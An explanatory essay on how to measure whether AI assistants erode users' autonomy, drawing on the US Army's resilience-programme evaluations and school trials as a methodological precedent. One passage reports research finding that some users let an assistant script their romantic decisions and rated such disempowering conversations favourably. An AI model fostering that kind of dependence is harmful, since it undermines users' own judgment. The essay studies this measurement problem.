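# Measuring whether AI assistants erode user autonomy

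## What is being measured and why it is hard

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots and agents that answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks. They run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a poll of 1,505 US adults, found that 65% had used an assistant in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Researchers, companies and governments want to know how this use affects people's autonomy, roughly their ability to judge and act for themselves. Assistants might reduce autonomy, or they might increase it, since people with good advice can do things they couldn't do before. Either change is hard to measure, and one ordinary case illustrates most of the difficulty.

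A man might have an assistant draft every difficult message he sends, such as a complaint to his landlord, an apology to his sister or a breakup text. Some people do this. ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) reports that Olivia Tai, an artist who sets up an AI "confession box" in American cities, collected admissions of an AI-written breakup text and an AI-written birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother.

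A man who has an AI assistant write his personal messages may be delegating well. Perhaps he is dyslexic, or his partner speaks another language. He knows what he wants to say, reads the draft, changes what is off and sends it. Or he may have lost a skill: he used to write such messages himself and now can't without the assistant, though he still knows what he wants to say. Or he may have stopped deciding for himself. He asks whether he ought to be angry, whether the relationship is worth keeping and what to say about it, and he sends whatever comes back. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found people who apparently ran their romantic lives this way, asking for "the script" over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, in words like "it wasn't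 me". Severe cases were rare, at fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Alternatively, after a hundred good drafts, the man may have learned how to apologize well. About a quarter of the chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's poll use a bot to rehearse personal encounters, which looks more like practice than giving up autonomy.

Someone who counted the man's AI-drafted messages would get the same number in every one of these cases.

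### The terms

Autonomy means forming one's own beliefs and values and acting on them, with the competence to do so, though there are competing definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, divides autonomy into authenticity (one's values are really one's own), agency (the freedom and opportunity to act on them) and competence (the understanding, planning and self-control that the other two require).

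Independent judgment is a narrower concept. It means reaching a conclusion through one's own assessment and being able to defend it. That conclusion can be that one does not know. A person can also take advice and still judge independently. The man does so if he can explain why he owes his sister an apology, even if the assistant wrote every word of the apology.

Reliance is acting on an AI's output. It is appropriate when the user accepts good output and rejects bad output. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, or that the user had good reason to reject. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. For example, someone in a hurry may copy an answer they doubt. The paper also discusses underreliance, where a person rejects advice that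 would have helped. If a study measured only overreliance, a user who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Offloading is handing a mental task to a tool. People used shopping lists this way long before chatbots, and they may lose nothing they care about by doing so. Deskilling is losing a skill, or never gaining it, because a tool does the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI support.

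Whether deskilling matters depends on the skill. Sharma and colleagues argue that a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars, but has GPS, is no less empowered. They count a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value or to act on those values. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish narrow deskilling, such as slower mental arithmetic after calculators, from broad deskilling across reasoning, writing and judgment. They worry about broad deskilling because assistants still make mistakes in these areas and because people need critical thinking for almost every other decision. Better assistants would weaken only the first reason, though Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a better system's errors are harder to catch.

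### From an idea to a score

Autonomy is what psychologists call a construct, a quality they can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can, such as answers and actions. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the intended construct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites two classic threats to construct validity from the psychologist Samuel Messick: a test can leave out part of the construct, and its scores can depend on things outside the construct.

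Suppose researchers timed a man writing a complaint without his AI assistant. The test wouldn't show whether complaining was his own idea, which is a large part of autonomy, and his typing speed would affect his score. Peh and colleagues explain that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The timed letter may be a good measure of letter-writing, but interpreting it as a measure of autonomy would be a mistake.

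The easiest scores to collect come from self-report, meaning what people say about themselves in questionnaires or interviews. Researchers can instead observe what people do. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 scales of AI literacy (the ability to understand and use AI), of which only 3 tested performance. They point out that people's beliefs about their skill are a different construct from the skill itself.

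People's beliefs about their skill can differ from their actual skill within one sitting. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant clearly helped people while they had it. In later rounds without it, they showed no reliable advantage over a comparison group, yet after playing unaided they rated their own success higher than the comparison group did. Self-report is still useful, because only the person making an apology can tell a researcher whether it felt like their own.

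### Making a fair comparison

A score means little without something to compare it with. The obvious comparison, between people who use AI and people who do not, suffers from confounding, which occurs when a third factor, such as age, affects both how much AI people use and how they score. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults never use chatbots, rising to roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. Users would probably score higher on a test of quick recall because they are younger on average. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for every difference between the groups. For example, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and people who lack interest may differ from users in many other ways.

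The direction of causation is also hard to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment related to critical thinking. The tools may have weakened their critical thinking, or people who dislike hard thinking may use the tools more often.

Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the assistant. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 354 people online and randomly chose 191 of them to have an assistant for 12 fraction problems. The other 163, the control group, worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same 3 problems. This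 is an AI-off test, which measures what people can do without the AI after a period of using it. The group that had the assistant solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for the control group.

Gaps on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers often convert them into an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores scatter:

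$$d = \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of control}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \frac{0.57 - 0.74}{0.38} \approx -0.45$$

The standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.34, which combine to about 0.38, so the assistant group finished a little under half a standard deviation behind, or half a problem out of three. Expressing the gap in standard deviations compares it with the ordinary variation between people. It does not establish whether half a fraction problem matters or whether the gap would still be there a week later.

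Random assignment protects a comparison only if the groups stay as assigned. Selection is a difference between groups that comes from who entered or stayed in them rather than from how they were treated. One common cause is attrition, the loss of participants during a study, which was a serious problem in the fraction experiment. Liu and colleagues discarded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But participants with the assistant could meet the practice requirement by typing "answer?". The control group lost 43 of its 163 members (26%), while the assistant group lost 6 of 191 (3%). People who could not do fractions had mostly left the control group but could easily have remained in the assistant group, so part of the gap in results may only reflect who was left.

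Liu and colleagues noted this problem themselves and repeated the experiment with 667 people, this time screening them with a pretest that everyone took unaided. Exclusions were nearly equal, at 11.7% with the assistant and 12.9% without. The loss shrank to less than half its original size, at *d* = −0.20, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from −0.36 to −0.03. The better screening may not explain all of the shrinkage, since the researchers also changed what the control group saw on screen.

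### Why autonomy is harder than fractions

Researchers have often measured reliance by counting how often people switch to an adviser's answer. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, this method assumes separate pieces of advice and a known correct answer, such as the solution to a fractions problem. When a man drafts a breakup text over ten rounds of back-and-forth with an assistant, the advice doesn't come in separate pieces and the text has no correct version. Even a full transcript often omits users' values and later actions, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment.

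Companies have plenty of data on engagement and user ratings, but these measures can look good even when an assistant erodes autonomy. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, warns that anticipating people's wishes and sparing them effort can erode autonomy while counting as success on measures of engagement or efficiency. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. The study leaves open whether this reflects a weakness of short-term ratings or a robust human desire to defer.

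Users may not notice a loss of autonomy, partly because they would need good judgment to see that their judgment had worsened. In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 42% of users said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had worsened it, yet 39% said they were growing overly dependent on it for answers. These figures are compatible, since the 42% and the 39% could be entirely different people, and one person could also sincerely believe both things. But a one-off poll has no earlier test scores for comparison, so it cannot show whether anyone's thinking changed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that software developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, and speed is surely easier to judge than autonomy.

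People also choose how much to use an assistant, and they go on choosing inside an experiment. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of those with the assistant said they used it mainly to get answers, 27% used it for hints or clarification, and 12% left it alone. On the AI-off problems they solved 65%, 76% and 89% respectively. It is tempting to conclude that copying does the damage, and it may. But the people who left the assistant alone also beat the control group, which scored 77% and never had one, and ignoring a sidebar does not teach anybody fractions. They were probably better or keener from the start, in ways that three easy pretest problems could not pick up. (There were only 37 of them, so luck may have helped.)

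It is also hard to find people who do not use AI to compare with those who do. In *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed 1,054 British undergraduates in 2026 and found that 95% use AI in some form. That leaves about fifty who do not, and they are unlikely to be typical students. Among US adults, Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that use on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. But Gottfried and colleagues had already found about a quarter of US adults using chatbots daily in February. Differences in wording or sampling may explain the mismatch, but even the amount of use, which is easier to measure than its effect on autonomy, is uncertain. Avoiding chatbots also does not mean avoiding AI, since six in ten US adults read the AI summaries above search results.

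When METR tried to time developers on tasks with and without AI, more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without it. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It judged its data unreliable and likely to understate the speed-up, because the missing people and tasks were those with the most to gain from AI. In a study of autonomy, even the direction of the error would be hard to guess, because people who refuse to spend a week without an assistant may be the most dependent on it or may be the ones who use it best.

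### A precedent

Researchers faced a similar problem when evaluating resilience programmes, which train soldiers, pupils or employees to withstand adversity and recover from it. Resilience, like autonomy, is an inner capacity that people value but nobody can see. Evaluators had to measure it across huge populations, mostly by questionnaire, and under pressure to report success. In the US Army's case, they announced success on evidence that outside reviewers found too weak. The parallel is not exact, because a resilience course is meant to raise the capacity that evaluators measure, while an assistant affects autonomy as a side effect of doing something else. The pressure around AI also comes from two sides, since companies would welcome proof that their assistants do no harm and critics would welcome proof that they do.

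## How the US Army evaluated its resilience training

In 2009, after years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army introduced a compulsory resilience programme called Comprehensive Soldier Fitness to prevent psychological harm, above all post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and depression. The programme cost $125 million, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Psychological Disorders in Service Members and Their Families* (2014), a review by an outside committee of experts.

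Much of the training came from the Penn Resiliency Program, which Martin Seligman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had developed to prevent depression in schoolchildren. The Army sent sergeants on a ten-day course, and they then taught the soldiers in their own companies, roughly a hundred each. In one exercise, a soldier who has had bad news thinks through the worst outcome, then the best, then the most likely.

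The Army skipped the usual pilot trial with a small number of volunteers and was already introducing the course across the force when its evaluators set out to test it. *Does Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Work?* (Eidelson and Soldz, 2012), by two psychologists who became prominent critics of the programme, quotes Seligman's recollection that General George Casey told him, "We are ready to bet it will prevent depression, anxiety, and PTSD."

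### What the questionnaire asked

The Army measured results with the Global Assessment Tool (GAT), a confidential online questionnaire that every soldier had to complete once a year. It had 105 questions: 77 on "emotional fitness", 18 on "social fitness" and 5 each on family and spiritual fitness. For most questions, soldiers rated statements about themselves, such as "I can usually fit myself into any situation" or "My life has lasting meaning". In a block of 24 questions, they rated virtues, such as bravery, from "never" to "always".

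The GAT had no scale for PTSD. Steenkamp, Litz and Nash (2013), in *Posttraumatic stress disorder prevention in troops*, concluded that an evaluation based on it could not show whether the programme prevented the disorder. They added that a person can function well psychologically and still develop PTSD, so a high score on the GAT's scales would not show prevention either.

Eidelson and Soldz wrote that the GAT contained no validated measure of depression. *The Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Program Evaluation*, by the Army's evaluators (Lester, Harms and colleagues, 2011), lists a ten-question depression scale, with items such as "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless", and credits it to the researchers behind the PHQ-9, a standard screening questionnaire. Both statements can be true, because the Army's scale is an adaptation. It has ten questions with five possible answers each, while the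 PHQ-9 has nine questions with four. The Army's next study, *The Comprehensive Soldier and Family Fitness Program Evaluation* (Harms, Herian and colleagues, 2013), reports that nobody had rigorously validated the adapted scales before the Army began using them. Eidelson and Soldz were right about validation, but their wording could leave a reader thinking that the GAT didn't ask about depression.

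The disagreement matters less because the training made no clear difference on the depression scale. Soldiers in brigades with trainers averaged 20.6 out of 100, against 21.4 in the other brigades, and the gap could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). The Army announced better psychological health even though there was no clear improvement on this scale, the one closest to an illness it had set out to prevent.

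### The 2011 evaluation

Lester and colleagues published their results in December 2011 in the third of a series of Army reports. They compared four brigades that received a total of 96 trainers with four that received none. Soldiers took the GAT in early 2010, in October 2010 and in April 2011. The evaluators focused on the last six months because the Army did not publish detailed lesson plans until October.

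The evaluation began with 12,529 soldiers in the brigades with trainers and 9,479 in the comparison brigades, but by April 2011 only 6,739 and 3,218 remained in the data. The evaluators first excluded 744 soldiers who had given the same answer to a whole run of questions. After that exclusion, the training group lost 44.5% of its soldiers and the comparison group lost 64.7%, as soldiers changed posts, left the Army, or were wounded or killed in combat. Lester and colleagues found no significant difference in October scores between soldiers who dropped out and those who stayed. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how the missing soldiers fared afterwards, and the evaluators did not calculate bounds on how far the losses could have shifted the result.

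In April 2011 the training group averaged 68.04 out of 100 for emotional fitness and the comparison group 66.74, a gap of 1.31 points before rounding. The training group also did significantly better on seven other scales and subscales out of 19. The largest effect had a partial eta squared of 0.002, meaning that being in a brigade with trainers accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in scores not explained by the other factors in the analysis.

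Lester and colleagues wrote on the first page of their summary that there was now "sound scientific evidence" that the programme worked. The Army News Service reported that the training was "working well", and dozens of websites carried the story.

Anyone who tries to turn the 1.31 points into an effect size *d* runs into a problem. The main results table gives standard deviations of 0.23 for the comparison group and 0.16 for the training group. If these figures were right, most soldiers in each group would have scored within a quarter of a point of one another's average, and *d* would be above 6, which nobody believes. They look like standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in an average and not the spread of individual scores. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so it is easy to work backwards:

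$$0.23 \times \sqrt{3218} \approx 13.0 \qquad\qquad 0.16 \times \sqrt{6739} \approx 13.1$$

The two groups come out with nearly the same spread, as one would expect, and the effect size is

$$d \approx \frac{1.31}{13.1} \approx 0.10$$

Another table in the same evaluation supports this reading. It labels similar figures "SE" and gives *d* as 0.13 for soldiers aged 18 to 24 and 0.05 for older ones. The labels on two comparisons of soldiers' ages also look swapped, since each has the other group's sample size. These slips in presentation do not affect the averages. With a *d* of 0.10, the average soldier in the training group scored higher than about 54% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there had been no effect.

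Only part of this gap came from soldiers improving. Between October and April, emotional fitness rose by 0.54 points in the training group and fell by 0.46 points in the comparison group. The comparison group's largest drop was 1.82 points, on the list of virtues, where the training group's score hardly changed. Lester and colleagues suggested that training might protect soldiers from a natural decline, but something else that winter could have caused the drop in the comparison brigades.

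The announcement was also broader than the study. Lester and colleagues had tested only the effect of the trainers, and they mention in a footnote that the programme's online courses had no effect on GAT scores. Of the 66 trainers who answered a survey, 18 had not served as their company's trainer at any point in the study. As Harms and colleagues later argued, this could have made a real benefit look smaller. The evaluation therefore compared brigades that had been sent trainers with brigades that had not, and some soldiers in the first group may never have had a lesson.

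### The critics and the Army's answers

Eidelson and Soldz asked the Army to consider retracting the evaluation. Neither side was neutral. Eidelson and Soldz had attacked the programme before, and they belonged to the Coalition for an Ethical Psychology, which campaigned against psychologists' involvement in military interrogations. Lester was a research psychologist in the programme he was evaluating, which had also commissioned the study. Readers can check most of the arguments on both sides against the published numbers.

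They first complained that the evaluators had measured the wrong thing. The Army had promised less PTSD, depression and suicide, but it reported a change in how soldiers described themselves. Lester and colleagues had already answered this by citing their two earlier reports. In those reports, soldiers who later used illicit drugs, committed violent crimes or killed themselves had scored lower on the GAT, and officers whom the Army promoted early had scored higher. The evaluators reasoned that raising scores should therefore improve behaviour.

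This does not follow, because cheerful, steady people may both score well on the GAT and stay out of trouble, in which case teaching someone to score better would change nothing else. Eidelson and Soldz also pointed out that soldiers might learn the "healthy" answers from the course or from taking the same questionnaire repeatedly. A soldier who has been taught for hours that resilient people solve their problems knows which answer is expected when he is asked whether he tries to solve his own. Researchers would face the same difficulty if an AI company added a feature that urged users to think for themselves and then asked them whether they did.

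Seligman and two colleagues defended the choice of course in a 2011 journal article, arguing that the Penn programme had produced measurable benefits in young people and that its effects on depression and anxiety were relevant to preventing PTSD. Eidelson and Soldz replied that a 2009 analysis of the Penn trials had found the evidence too inconsistent to support an overall conclusion. Harms and colleagues later acknowledged that there was no evidence that the Penn programme worked for adults or outside schools. This is a reason to expect less from the Army's version, but it doesn't show that the Army's version failed.

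The critics also objected that the Army had not assigned brigades to training at random. The evaluation's summary is easy to misread because it says that the eight brigades were "randomly selected", which refers only to how they were chosen for the study. Lester and colleagues describe no random draw to decide which four of the eight got trainers. They say that the other four went without because the trainers' course had too few places. The two groups already had significantly different scores in October 2010. The evaluators adjusted for those scores, which helps with differences that the GAT could detect in October but not with anything that happened later.

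Deployment was the obvious alternative explanation for differences between the groups. According to Eidelson and Soldz, about half of the soldiers in the training group were deployed during the study, while those in the comparison group mostly were not. The critics did not claim to know which way this biased the results. Combat might make soldiers more distressed, but it might also strengthen their friendships and confidence, and friendship showed the largest gap of any scale in the main comparison of April 2011 scores. In 2013, Harms and colleagues adjusted for deployment and believed that this allowed a meaningful test, but they conceded that they could not fully separate its effects from those of training.

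Lester and colleagues also wrote that there was no evidence of soldiers getting worse because of the training. Eidelson and Soldz called this highly misleading, and the scores support their criticism. The training group's average rose by about half a point, while individual scores varied by about 13 points. On any reasonable assumption, close to half of those soldiers scored lower in April than in October. Most of those declines were surely due to noise or ordinary life, but a small average gain can hide harm to some people, and the evaluators had no way to detect it. The critics suggested that the training might lead soldiers who believed they were protected to take more risks, make those who struggled afterward more ashamed and less likely to seek help, and displace coping methods that already worked. They had no evidence that any of this had happened either.

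### Why ten thousand soldiers can count as eight brigades

Their most technical objection, and probably their most damaging, concerned clustering. Standard statistical tests assume that each person's score is independent of everyone else's, but soldiers in one brigade share commanders, barracks, deployments and weather, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If a popular commander leaves, thousands of scores may dip at once, and a test that treats them as thousands of separate pieces of evidence will greatly understate the uncertainty in the results.

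The design effect measures how much too confident. If *m* is the number of people in each cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of two people in the same cluster, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The evaluation had 9,957 soldiers in eight brigades by April 2011, or about 1,245 in each. Suppose that the correlation within a brigade was 0.01, which is almost nothing. Then

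$$1 + (1245 - 1) \times 0.01 \approx 13.4$$

The 9,957 soldiers would provide about as much information as 740 independent ones. For emotional fitness, Lester and colleagues reported an *F* of 21.19. *F* compares the gap between groups with the gap expected by chance. Dividing 21.19 by the design effect leaves about 1.6. A comparison of eight brigades needs an *F* of about 6 to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance, so the result would no longer be significant.

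The correlation of 0.01 is an assumption. The published correlations describe smaller groups, and soldiers across a brigade are probably less alike than soldiers in the same company. Adjusting for October scores should reduce the correlation further. Trying other values is therefore worthwhile, to see how the answer changes.

| Assumed correlation within a brigade | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent soldiers | Corrected *F* |
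|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,957 | 21.2 |
| 0.001 | 2.2 | about 4,400 | 9.4 |
| 0.002 | 3.5 | about 2,900 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 13.4 | about 740 | 1.6 |

The result holds only if the correlation is below about 0.002, which is a very thin margin for a claim about the entire Army.

Lester and colleagues checked for clustering in a side analysis of 44 trainers. They found correlations between 0.001 and 0.036 among soldiers who shared a trainer, called these trivial to very small, and continued with ordinary methods. Ignoring the correlations was a modest error in the side analysis, since each trainer had about a hundred soldiers and a correlation of 0.01 would only double the design effect. The error was serious in the main comparison because the Army had assigned trainers by brigade, and even a tiny correlation matters a great deal when it applies across more than a thousand people.

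The same arithmetic would apply to a study that gave an AI assistant to four large schools and withheld it from four others. Adding schools would help much more than testing more pupils in each school, which would help very little.

### Medical records

The Army's next evaluation, by Harms and colleagues, again including Lester, appeared in April 2013 and was better in several ways. It used doctors' diagnoses as well as questionnaires and took some account of clustering and deployment. Harms and colleagues also thanked Soldz as a reviewer, which does not mean that he endorsed their conclusions.

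Harms and colleagues used the same eight brigades. They excluded soldiers who did not consent to research, missed one of the questionnaires or had come back from deployment before the training began, which left 7,230 of the original 22,008. Of these, 4,983 had trainers in their units and 2,247 did not. The evaluators counted diagnoses in the 120 days after a soldier returned from deployment or, for soldiers who had not deployed, in the 120 days after the April questionnaire.

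Doctors diagnosed anxiety, depression or PTSD in 4.4% of the training group and 5.1% of the comparison group. After adjustment for age, sex, rank and deployment, the odds of a diagnosis were 11% lower with training (odds ratio 0.89). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of a third in the odds to an increase of a fifth. The difference was much clearer for alcohol or drug abuse, at 1.2% against 2.8% (odds ratio 0.42, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61).

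Harms and colleagues concluded that training had reduced substance abuse diagnoses directly and mental health diagnoses indirectly, by making soldiers more optimistic and adaptable. The Institute of Medicine read the same study very differently a year later. Its committee wrote that there had been no change in the GAT factors and no difference in diagnoses. It had already judged the 2011 results not meaningful, because the improvements were so small. (Harms and colleagues replied to such criticism, as Lester and colleagues had, that small effects can add up across a large population.)

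The committee's summary does not match the published tables. It is correct about mental health diagnoses but not about substance abuse, where the difference was large and statistically significant. On the GAT, the training group did better in April 2011 on five of the six scales that Harms and colleagues examined, and nearly so on the sixth. The committee also described the 1.31-point gap between two groups in 2011 as a before-to-after improvement.

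The committee was more nearly right about the GAT, though, than it first appears. Harms and colleagues compared scores in April 2011 without adjusting for scores in October 2010, when the training officially began. They noticed the groups differed in October but dismissed the differences as trivial. The figures below compare those differences with the effects the evaluators credited to training, in points on the original scales, most of which ran from 1 to 5.

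| Scale | Gap in October 2010 | Estimated effect of training, April 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Optimism | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Good coping | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Friendship | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Character | −0.01 | +0.07 |
| Catastrophizing (lower is better) | −0.03 | −0.05 |

For adaptability and optimism, the supposed effect is the same size as the gap that already existed in October. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the October ones are raw averages and the April ones are adjusted for age, sex, rank and deployment. Some trainers had also been with their units since early 2010, so the October gap could include an early benefit from them. Still, it is hard to say from these figures that either quality grew because of what happened between October and April, and the whole claim about mental health depends on these two qualities.

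The substance abuse result is the best evidence for the programme in either study and deserves more attention than the Institute of Medicine gave it, though it should be read with caution. The evaluators had diagnoses going back to January 2008, but their model did not adjust for earlier substance abuse, so the comparison brigades may have had more heavy drinkers all along. A diagnosis also depends on someone sending the soldier to a doctor, so a few strict commanders could raise one brigade's numbers. The statistical model allowed for clustering in units that appear to be companies, which would not fully account for differences between brigades. The proposed mechanism predicted fewer substance abuse diagnoses in units with better average coping scores, but those units had more. Harms and colleagues treated this as probably an artefact.

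### Whether an indirect effect can stand in for a missing one

Harms and colleagues had found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses, yet they concluded that training reduced them. They got there by mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. Training might raise adaptability, and adaptability might in turn prevent illness. The evaluators estimated each step separately and multiplied the two. For adaptability, training went with a score 0.05 points higher, and each extra point in a unit's average went with a fall of 1.11 in the log odds of a diagnosis (the logarithm of the odds, which is what such models predict):

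$$0.05 \times (-1.11) \approx -0.06$$

The indirect effect was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.13 to −0.01. It would lower the rate of diagnosis from about 5.1% to 4.8%, which is about three fewer diagnoses per thousand soldiers.

Harms and colleagues cite statisticians who defend this procedure. When a cause works through several steps over a long period, its total effect may be too small for a study to detect, even if each step is detectable. Two real effects can also cancel out. For example, a course might prevent illness in some soldiers by making them more adaptable, but encourage others to report symptoms they would have hidden. Failing to find a total effect does not show that it is zero, and the interval from 0.67 to 1.19 is consistent with a sizeable benefit. If the Army had assigned training at random and there were good reason to think that adaptability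 prevents illness, the analysis would be a reasonable clue to how the training worked.

Both steps are uncertain here, so multiplying them gives an uncertain result. The first estimate is no larger than the gap that existed in October. The second is a correlation between units, and nobody assigned units to be adaptable, so it may not be causal. A good commander and a quiet posting may help soldiers both feel adaptable and stay well. Causation may also run backwards, since soldiers who were already becoming anxious in April would rate themselves as less adaptable and then be diagnosed later.

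The Army wanted to know whether soldiers who had the training were less likely to become ill. Even in a sound mediation analysis, an indirect effect can't establish that, because the training might also do harm by some other route. A study of AI assistants could go wrong in the same way. If an assistant made people more confident, and confident people generally made better decisions on their own, the assistant might still not have improved anyone's decisions. Researchers would have to examine the decisions to find out.

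### What became of the questionnaire

Later analysis of the GAT raised doubts about whether its scales measured separate things. The scales were so closely correlated that Harms and colleagues had to test each one in its own model. Soldiers' scores for character and good coping, for example, correlated at 0.68. The list of 24 virtues had an internal reliability of 0.98, which implies an average correlation of about 0.67 between any two virtues. In real people, traits such as bravery and humor vary more independently than that. The virtue scale may largely have measured how highly soldiers thought of themselves in general, or how willing they were to say so. It made up almost a third of the emotional fitness score on which the 2011 announcement relied.

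Harms and colleagues argued that the GAT's weaknesses had probably made the training look less effective than it was. Random error would have that effect, because it makes a difference between two groups harder to detect. But if the course had taught soldiers which answers sounded resilient, the error would have made the training look more effective than it was.

In *A Critical Examination of the U.S. Army's Comprehensive Soldier Fitness Program*, Nicholas Brown complained that on some points too little information was available for outside researchers to judge the programme independently of its creators.

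The Army's evaluators planned a replacement, GAT 3.0, for 2014 or 2015. They wanted fewer overlapping scales, questions that would make soldiers choose between statements instead of agreeing with every flattering one, and questions of varying difficulty, which would detect change better. By the time they recommended these changes, the Army had been giving soldiers the original questionnaire for more than three years.

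## What trials of school and workplace programmes found

The Army's training was based on a school course called the Penn Resiliency Program. Researchers have tested this course and similar programmes in schools and workplaces, often with better study designs than the Army's. Promising benefits in small studies mostly shrank, faded or disappeared in large ones. One workplace trial also measured how misleading it can be to compare people who take part in a programme with people who don't.

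### The Penn programme in English schools

The Penn programme teaches children aged about 10 to 14 to check gloomy thoughts against the evidence and to handle disputes calmly. Psychologists have disagreed about how well it works. According to *Evaluation of a Dutch school-based depression prevention program for youths*, Brunwasser and colleagues drew positive conclusions in 2009 from 17 controlled studies with 2,498 participants, an average of fewer than 150 per study. In a review, Stice and colleagues described the effects as not replicated across trials. *Where to Go from Here?*, a 2015 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), covered ten studies of the programme or its offshoots and found fewer depressive symptoms at all three follow-up points. But the programme's effect on depressive disorder varied widely between studies, for reasons the meta-analysis could not fully explain,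 so the average effect is a poor predictor of the result at another school.

In September 2007, three local authorities in England began offering the course to 11- and 12-year-olds in 22 schools as the UK Resilience Programme. *The UK Resilience Programme* (Challen, Machin and Gillham, 2014) analysed 2,844 pupils in 16 of the schools, more than Brunwasser's 17 studies had between them. The timetable determined which classes took the 18-hour course and which had their usual lessons. On the main outcome, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, pupils who had taken the course reported slightly fewer symptoms straight afterwards (*d* = 0.093, 95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.178), a difference about the size of the Army's gap in emotional fitness. It had disappeared a year later and was still absent after two years, so a study that ended with the lessons could have reported a success.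 There was no significant effect on anxiety or behaviour at any point.

The government's evaluation was a little more favourable. The final report of the *UK Resilience Programme Evaluation* (Challen, Noden and colleagues, 2011) also found short-term improvements in attendance and English results, neither of which depends on how pupils describe themselves. An earlier report, *UK Resilience programme evaluation* (Challen, Noden and colleagues, 2010), put the attendance gain at about 1.8 days over the school year. The English gain was still there a year later, but no measure available at two years showed a benefit.

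Weak delivery may be part of the reason. Of nine schools that the researchers revisited in the programme's third year, only two taught it as recommended, in 18 weekly sessions with no more than 15 pupils. Some had handed it to teaching assistants, and many staff thought it involved too much "teacher talk". But they liked the ideas behind it, and most said they used the skills themselves. Although the programme had no lasting effect, pupils often named it among their favourite lessons, and seven of the nine schools were still teaching it to the whole year group.

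An average can also hide gains for some pupils. More than half scored 7 or lower out of 52 on the depression questionnaire, and a child who starts at zero cannot improve. The evaluators found larger effects among poorer pupils, those with low marks and those who began with more symptoms, and a few of these gains lasted a year. But very few of the differences between groups were strongly significant. Some schools tried teaching only the pupils at risk and found the groups very hard to manage, so larger effects among these pupils are not enough reason to exclude the others.

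### Mindfulness lessons in 84 schools

Classes chosen because they are free at the right hour may differ from other classes. In the MYRIAD trial, described in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) instead assigned schools at random. They assigned 43 UK secondary schools to teach ten lessons of mindfulness, which means paying attention to one's thoughts, feelings and surroundings with curiosity and kindness, and another 42 to continue their usual teaching on relationships and health. One of these 42 soon withdrew, leaving 84 schools and 8,376 pupils, who were 12 years old on average.

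The three main outcomes were risk of depression, social and emotional difficulties, and well-being. At the one-year follow-up, 87% of pupils answered questionnaires covering all three. The two groups differed by 0.005, 0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations respectively, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. The confidence intervals ruled out an average benefit larger than 0.07 standard deviations on any of the outcomes.

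The trial could be this precise because it had 84 schools, compared with the Army's eight brigades. The correlation between depression scores in the same school was 0.018, nine times the level at which the Army's main result would have stopped being significant. But each school had only about 86 pupils at follow-up, so the design effect was about 2.5, and the 7,238 pupils who answered the depression questionnaire provided about as much statistical information as 2,900 independent pupils would have.

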